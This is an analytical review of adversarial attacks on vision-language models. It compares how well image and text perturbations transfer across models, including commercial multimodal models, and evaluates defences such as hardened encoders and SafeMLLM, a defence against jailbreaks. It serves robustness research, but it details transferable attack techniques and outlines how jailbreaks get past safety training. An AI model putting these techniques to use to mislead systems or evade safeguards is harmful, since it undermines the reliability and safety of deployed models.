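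A low success rate does not always mean that a model is robust. Attacks from the other four models succeeded against ViLT in only 13% to 22% of cases, but VQAttack succeeded in 79%, the highest rate of all, when it started from ViLT's own public version. The low rates seem to reflect a poor match between ViLT and perturbations made for the other models, from which it differs in at least two ways. ViLT cuts images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while the others use 16 by 16. Its pre-training also lacked a task that the others share, in which the model learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors when it processes them separately.

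An operator could therefore gain some protection by not revealing which public model a system is based on. An attacker who guessed wrong would usually have succeeded in 20% to 50% of cases instead of about 75%, and couldn't find out without querying the system. But the five models in this experiment had much in common. According to their papers, all five were pre-trained on the same four collections of images and captions, although some also had versions trained on more data. Success against a less closely related model could well be lower.

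### Why the rates can't be compared with VLAttack's

The two papers share only one combination, an attack from the public ViLT on a fine-tuned ViLT with VQAv2. VLAttack succeeded in 78.05% of cases and VQAttack in 79.00%. These rates are not enough to establish that VQAttack does just as well without queries, because differences between the experiments push the rates in both directions.

VLAttack had the advantage of many attempts on each input. VQAttack was also held to the stricter definition of a wrong answer, and it was tested on questions that all five models got right, so ViLT's answers to them were probably harder to change.

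On the other hand, VQAttack could change more than one word, and it used the random resizing and padding that probably helped raise SSP's success rate by 11 points between the two papers. That gain is far larger than the one-point difference between VLAttack and VQAttack. A fair comparison would require running both attacks on the same questions and counting errors in the same way.

### Are larger models more robust?

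Yin and colleagues also suggest that models with more parameters are more robust. Their evidence is that attacks computed on VLMo-Large had a lower average success rate than those computed on VLMo-Base (25.51% compared with 29.33%). But this measures how useful VLMo-Large is as a source of attacks, not how hard it is to fool.

The results with the two models as targets are better evidence. These are the success rates from the same sources, without the doubtful figures:

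| Source and dataset | Against VLMo-Base | Against VLMo-Large |
|---|---|---|
| TCL, VQAv2 | 47.48% | 30.46% |
| Target's own public version, VQAv2 | 75.04% | 61.60% |
| ViLT, TextVQA | 19.50% | 8.40% |
| ALBEF, TextVQA | 28.30% | 16.20% |
| TCL, TextVQA | 34.00% | 18.60% |
| Target's own public version, TextVQA | 66.20% | 48.70% |

VLMo-Large was harder to fool in every case, by 11 to 18 points. The claim therefore holds for these two models, and this evidence is stronger than the comparison Yin and colleagues cite. However, the size of the gap depends on the attack. When each model was attacked from its own public version on VQAv2, the gap was 25 points for Co-Attack and 4 for SSP.

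One pair of models can't establish a general rule. VLMo-Large is also more accurate than VLMo-Base, scoring 79.94 on a VQAv2 test set compared with 76.64, according to *VLMo*. It may have assigned higher confidence to its answers to the selected questions. An attacker with the larger model's public version could still change more than 60% of its correct answers on VQAv2 without querying the target.

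## Later tests: other architectures, current multimodal models and defences

In the original VLAttack experiments, every target was a fine-tuned version of the attacker's source model. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025), in *MAA*, tried VLAttack on other targets, as one of several baselines for a new attack of their own. They computed the perturbations on a version of CLIP with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and tested them on image-text retrieval with the Flickr30K dataset. The image budget was 4/255, and one word could change. These are the shares of images for which the correct caption no longer ranked first:

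| Target model | VLAttack, image only | VLAttack, image and text | BERT-Attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (the source itself) | 99.88% | 99.86% | 28.34% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.34% | 30.49% | 24.79% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 13.41% | 41.31% | 30.27% |
| ALBEF | 2.92% | 11.29% | 9.18% |
| TCL | 6.11% | 14.49% | 9.59% |

The image changes fooled the source model almost every time but rarely fooled ALBEF. Most of the 11% success rate came from the changed word, since BERT-Attack alone reached 9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that word changes transfer better because most of these models have the same text encoder. VLAttack's layer-by-layer loss gave only a small advantage over an ordinary PGD attack on the image, which succeeded in 2.82% of cases on ALBEF and 8.94% on the ResNet version of CLIP.

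These rates are far below the 78% that VLAttack reached on ViLT, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The perturbation budget was a quarter of the original 16/255. CLIP has no multimodal encoder, so the multimodal part of VLAttack's image loss does not apply. The changed images also had to be enlarged from 224 to 384 pixels a side for ALBEF and TCL, which may have weakened the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues treated VLAttack as a pure transfer attack, apparently without its usual queries to the target.

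The smaller budget probably explains only part of the gap. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that raising the budget from 2/255 to 16/255 increased the success rate of the set-level guidance attack (SGA) from 32% to 47% when transferring from ALBEF to CLIP. The choice of source model can matter more. VLAttack succeeded against TCL in 41.62% of cases with ALBEF as the source, nearly three times its rate with CLIP as the source.

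The box-drawing results can be compared more closely with the original ones, because both sets of experiments used a budget of 4/255 for this task. Zhang and colleagues computed the attack on an ALBEF model for retrieval and tested it on an ALBEF model for locating objects in the RefCOCO+ dataset. Accuracy fell from 51.24% to 42.38%, a net loss of about one correct box in six. In the original experiments, VLAttack spoiled 57% of OFA's correct boxes and 94% of UniTAB's. The budget cannot explain this gap, though the dataset and models also differed. When VLAttack was computed on CLIP instead, it reduced accuracy only to 46.52%, whereas BERT-Attack alone reduced it to 43.08%.

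VLAttack lost most of its effect on captioning, which depends on the image alone. The CIDEr score of BLIP's captions fell from 131.43 to 127.64 with CLIP as the source model and to 114.12 with ALBEF. In the original experiment, which used OFA as both source and target and four times the budget, the score fell from 145 to 2.

### Newer attacks transfer further

VLAttack's low success rates in the re-test don't mean that the targets are robust. Like VLAttack, Zhang and colleagues' own attack, MAA, compares the original and changed images layer by layer, but it uses many enlarged and shifted views of the changed image. A vision transformer cuts every image along the same grid, and the shifted views keep the perturbation from depending on where the cuts fall. The views matter more than the layer-by-layer loss. Removing them lowered MAA's success rate on ALBEF from 32.45% to 12.62%, close to VLAttack's,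 while removing the loss lowered it only to 27.63%.

Fenglong Ma also co-authored *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to VLAttack. Liu and colleagues criticise VLAttack for needing many queries and weighting every layer equally. Their attack weights the layers by importance and moves the image towards wrong captions as well as away from the right one. It takes most of its replacement words from a collection of word vectors designed to keep synonyms close together, whereas BERT may suggest "hate" in place of "love". Liu and colleagues did not include VLAttack in their comparisons.

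Ren and colleagues' attack, SimVLA, is a simplified version of earlier methods. DeBias-Attack, by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tries to remove the part of a perturbation that works only on the source model. All four papers tested SGA on the same retrieval task, so it can serve as a common reference:

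| New attack | Image budget | CLIP to ALBEF: SGA | CLIP to ALBEF: new attack | ALBEF to CLIP: SGA | ALBEF to CLIP: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA | 4/255 | 14.86% | 31.80% | 38.65% | 39.14% |
| HQA-VLAttack | 2/255 | 13.40% | 25.13% | 33.38% | 52.15% |
| SimVLA | 2/255 | 12.41% | 22.00% | 32.39% | 52.52% |
| DeBias-Attack | 8/255 | 22.84% | 61.52% | 37.05% | 70.06% |

The four attacks cannot be ranked against each other because their budgets differ, but each can be compared with SGA in its own row. When transferred from CLIP to ALBEF, all four at least nearly doubled SGA's success rate. From ALBEF to CLIP, MAA gained almost nothing over SGA, while the others gained 19 to 33 percentage points. The rates against CLIP are higher partly because CLIP is more sensitive to wording. BERT-Attack, used alone, succeeded in about 29% of cases on CLIP, compared with 9% on ALBEF.

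SimVLA is the clearest evidence that fitting an attack more closely to the source model can make it worse on other models. SGA and several later attacks change the text, then the image, then the text again. When Ren and colleagues removed the second text change from SGA, the changed image-text pairs matched slightly better on ALBEF, the source model, so the attack was weaker there. But its success rate on CLIP rose from 32.39% to 35.71%. Removing the step didn't always help. It lowered the success rate on TCL from 54.69% to 53.00% for SA-AET, the strongest earlier attack in their comparison.

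SimVLA leaves the step out and chooses which word to change based on its connection to the picture, not just its importance in the sentence. It took 2,873 seconds to process the dataset, compared with 8,040 for SA-AET. Its success rate on ALBEF itself was slightly lower than SA-AET's (94.79% compared with 97.08%), but on CLIP it led by 15 points. Changing the text first gave 52.52% on CLIP, compared with 41.60% for changing the image first, although on TCL the difference was only about one point. Starting with the image appears to be a disadvantage for an attack with a single attempt, but VLAttack, which also starts with the image, can query its target and try again.

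To explain the overfitting, Yu and colleagues computed perturbations on the average of all the images in a dataset, which shows nothing in particular. These perturbations still worked on CLIP, their source model, but transferred poorly to ALBEF and TCL. Yu and colleagues conclude that part of a perturbation exploits peculiarities of the source model and has little to do with the image. With ALBEF as the source, subtracting most of that part raised the success rate on CLIP from 56.93% to 70.06%. On TCL, which resembles ALBEF, the rate fell slightly, from 93.26% to 91.89%. That fits their explanation, because exploiting ALBEF's peculiarities helps an attack on TCL if TCL shares them.

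The gains also extend to captioning. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, HQA-VLAttack examples computed on ALBEF lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 104.6, compared with 116.0 under SGA. DeBias-Attack lowered the score from 133.3 to 56.3 in Yu and colleagues' captioning test, which used a budget of 8/255.

### The image encoder as a shared weak point

Multimodal large language models accept images as well as text and answer in free text. They usually consist of an image encoder, a small module that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model, and the language model itself. Developers often reuse a public image encoder, such as CLIP's. An attacker who knows which encoder a model contains therefore has a public copy of part of the target, much as in the VLAttack experiments.

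Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, tested how well an attack works when it targets only the image encoder. Their attack turns the encoder's output vectors for the image patches away from their original directions, as VLAttack does at every layer. VEAttack uses neither the language model nor the question. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the average CIDEr score of three models (OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5) fell from 104.8 to 5.8 on the COCO dataset. Accuracy fell from 33.3% to 8.1% on TextVQA and from 66.2% to 36.3% on VQAv2.

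The questions themselves may explain the smaller effect on VQAv2. Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA relies more on the prompt's text in question answering than in captioning. Many VQAv2 questions also need only a yes or no answer, so a model that misreads the picture will often be right by chance.

A second experiment supports that explanation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *QAVA* that VLAttack changes an image for one particular question, and that the model may still answer other questions about the same image correctly. Their attack distorts the output of the module between the image encoder and the language model, using ten random questions unrelated to the image. On 32 images with 50 questions each, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, it lowered InstructBLIP's score from 78.00 to 44.85. An attack given all 50 questions lowered the score only slightly further, to 42.41.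 Under the QAVA attack, the score fell from 94 to 74 on yes-or-no questions, and from 67 to 22 on questions whose answers were neither yes-or-no nor numerical.

QAVA also shows how much transfer depends on the parts that models share. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP have the same kind of image encoder and connecting module but different language models. Perturbations computed on BLIP-2 lowered InstructBLIP's score to between 45 and 48, almost as low as with perturbations computed on InstructBLIP itself. LLaVA has a different image encoder, and perturbations computed on InstructBLIP lowered its score only from 78 to between 64 and 69.

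VEAttack had the same limitation. Even with a budget of 16/255, perturbations computed on CLIP lowered the captioning score of Qwen-VL, which uses a different image encoder, only from 138.5 to 131.2. A different encoder doesn't always give this much protection, since MiniGPT-4 also uses one and its score fell from 96.7 to 55.2.

### Measurements on commercial models

The evidence on commercial models is much weaker, mainly because of how the experiments count success. Yu and colleagues altered images using DeBias-Attack on ALBEF, then asked several models to describe them. They used CLIP to score how well each description matched its image, and counted a success when the score fell below the average for unaltered inputs. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 30.80% of cases on Qwen2-VL, 62.37% on GPT-4o-mini, 67.46% on GPT-4o and 67.71% on Claude 3.5.

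Without any attack, about half of the descriptions should fall below their own average, so the rates for the three commercial models are only 12 to 18 points above chance. The 30.80% for Qwen2-VL is below chance, which is hard to reconcile with the stated definition. DeBias-Attack did have more effect than SA-AET, whose rates were 7 to 15 points lower on these four models, but the experiment doesn't measure how often the models misdescribed a picture.

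Ren and colleagues tested newer models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from March and April 2026. They computed the attacks on ALBEF with a budget of 2/255 and one changed word, then asked each model whether the text matched the image. An answer of "mismatch" counted as a success:

| Model | SGA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.60% | 51.38% | 70.58% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 68.57% | 61.44% | 72.43% |
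| GPT-5 Mini | 47.44% | 22.66% | 49.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.70% | 31.50% | 56.40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.03% | 19.24% | 45.16% |

A caption with a changed word may no longer match the picture, which would make "mismatch" the right answer. The prompt included an instruction to overlook small differences, but changing the name of the main object is not a small difference. Ren and colleagues give no rates for unaltered pairs or for pairs with only the text changed, so the effect of the image perturbation is unknown.

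The order of the attacks suggests that the words caused many of the errors. SA-AET beats SGA in every transfer between retrieval models described above, yet on GPT-5.5 its rate was less than half of SGA's. If the perturbed images were causing the errors, the attack that transfers better should have had the higher rate. The table is therefore poor evidence that small image changes computed on a model from 2021 still mislead commercial models from 2026. It doesn't show that those models are robust, either. Liu and colleagues give examples of changed images that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet described wrongly, but the examples don't show how often this happens.

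### Defences against wrong answers

The most direct defence is to train the image encoder on perturbed images. TeCoA (2023) and FARE (2024) are versions of CLIP's encoder that their developers trained in this way, with perturbations of up to 4/255. Mei and colleagues put each of them into LLaVA-1.5-7B in place of the ordinary encoder and attacked with a budget of 8/255. These are the CIDEr scores of the captions on COCO:

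| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Attack computed on CLIP | Attack computed on TeCoA | Attack computed on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 38.7 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 | 54.5 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 25.1 | 48.6 |

The protection has a price on ordinary images. LLaVA's score fell by 24% with TeCoA and by 11% with FARE. In return, perturbations computed on the ordinary CLIP encoder had almost no effect. (TeCoA's score even appears to rise under attack, probably because the attacked scores come from 500 images and the others from the full dataset.)

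Attacks are much more effective when the attacker uses a hardened encoder as the source. A LLaVA with FARE keeps nearly half of its score under an attack computed on FARE itself, but only a quarter under one computed on TeCoA, so FARE is less robust than the first test suggests. The budget in this experiment was twice the one used in training, and both encoders might be more robust within the training budget.

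Attacks computed on hardened encoders also work better against other models. Perturbations computed on FARE lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 8.9 and Qwen-VL's from 138.5 to 101.4. Perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP lowered them much less. Mei and colleagues explain that superficial changes don't affect a hardened encoder, so an attacker has to find changes that also disturb other encoders. Publishing a hardened encoder therefore at least partly protects the systems that adopt it, but it also gives attackers a better tool against other systems.

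Training the image encoder also does not protect against changes to the text. Ren and colleagues attacked TeCoA and FARE on image-text retrieval, again with ALBEF as the source model. SimVLA's success rate was 64.60% on TeCoA and 52.20% on FARE, compared with 52.52% on ordinary CLIP. The comparison may be unfair to the hardened encoders, because their rates may include images that they had already matched wrongly before the attack. Their rates for this direction of retrieval are all exact multiples of 0.1%, as they would be if the count covered all 1,000 test images.

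Simpler defences had little effect. Compressing the changed images as JPEGs lowered SimVLA's success rate on CLIP from 52.52% to 49.69%, and reducing the number of brightness levels lowered it to 50.67%. Ren and colleagues also considered a defender who knows which word the attacker changed. Replacing or deleting that word lowered SGA's success rate from 32.39% to 30.31% or 27.85%, depending on the method.

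### SafeMLLM and unsafe answers

All the attacks so far aim to produce wrong answers, such as a false caption or the wrong colour. A jailbreak attack instead gets a model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The two failures are largely independent, so a model that describes pictures perfectly can still give dangerous instructions.

Yin, Ma and Chen later worked on a defence against jailbreaks, described in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins with a version of LLaVA trained with VLGuard, an existing safety-training method. This model resisted an attack that writes the harmful words into a picture, but failed against attackers who had its parameters and could optimise an image or text.

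Their method, SafeMLLM, alternates between attack and defence. In the attack step, it looks for perturbations that make the model likely to agree to harmful requests. In the defence step, it trains the model to refuse despite them, while a second loss on ordinary images and questions preserves normal performance. The perturbations replace the vectors that the language model would receive from an image or from added text, so they cover both kinds of input and don't require running the image encoder.

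Yin and colleagues tested SafeMLLM on two sizes each of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, against six jailbreak methods that use images, text or both. They report that it defended effectively against all these kinds of attack, even when the attacker had the defended model's parameters, and did not worsen the models' answers to ordinary questions.

SafeMLLM changes the connecting module and the language model but not the image encoder, so an image perturbed as in VLAttack or VEAttack would still produce the same distorted vectors. The training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests despite such distortions. It doesn't teach the model to answer ordinary questions correctly under the same conditions, because its examples of ordinary questions use unperturbed images. The experiments measured only harmful compliance and normal performance, so they don't test whether SafeMLLM fixes the weakness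 that VLAttack exploits.
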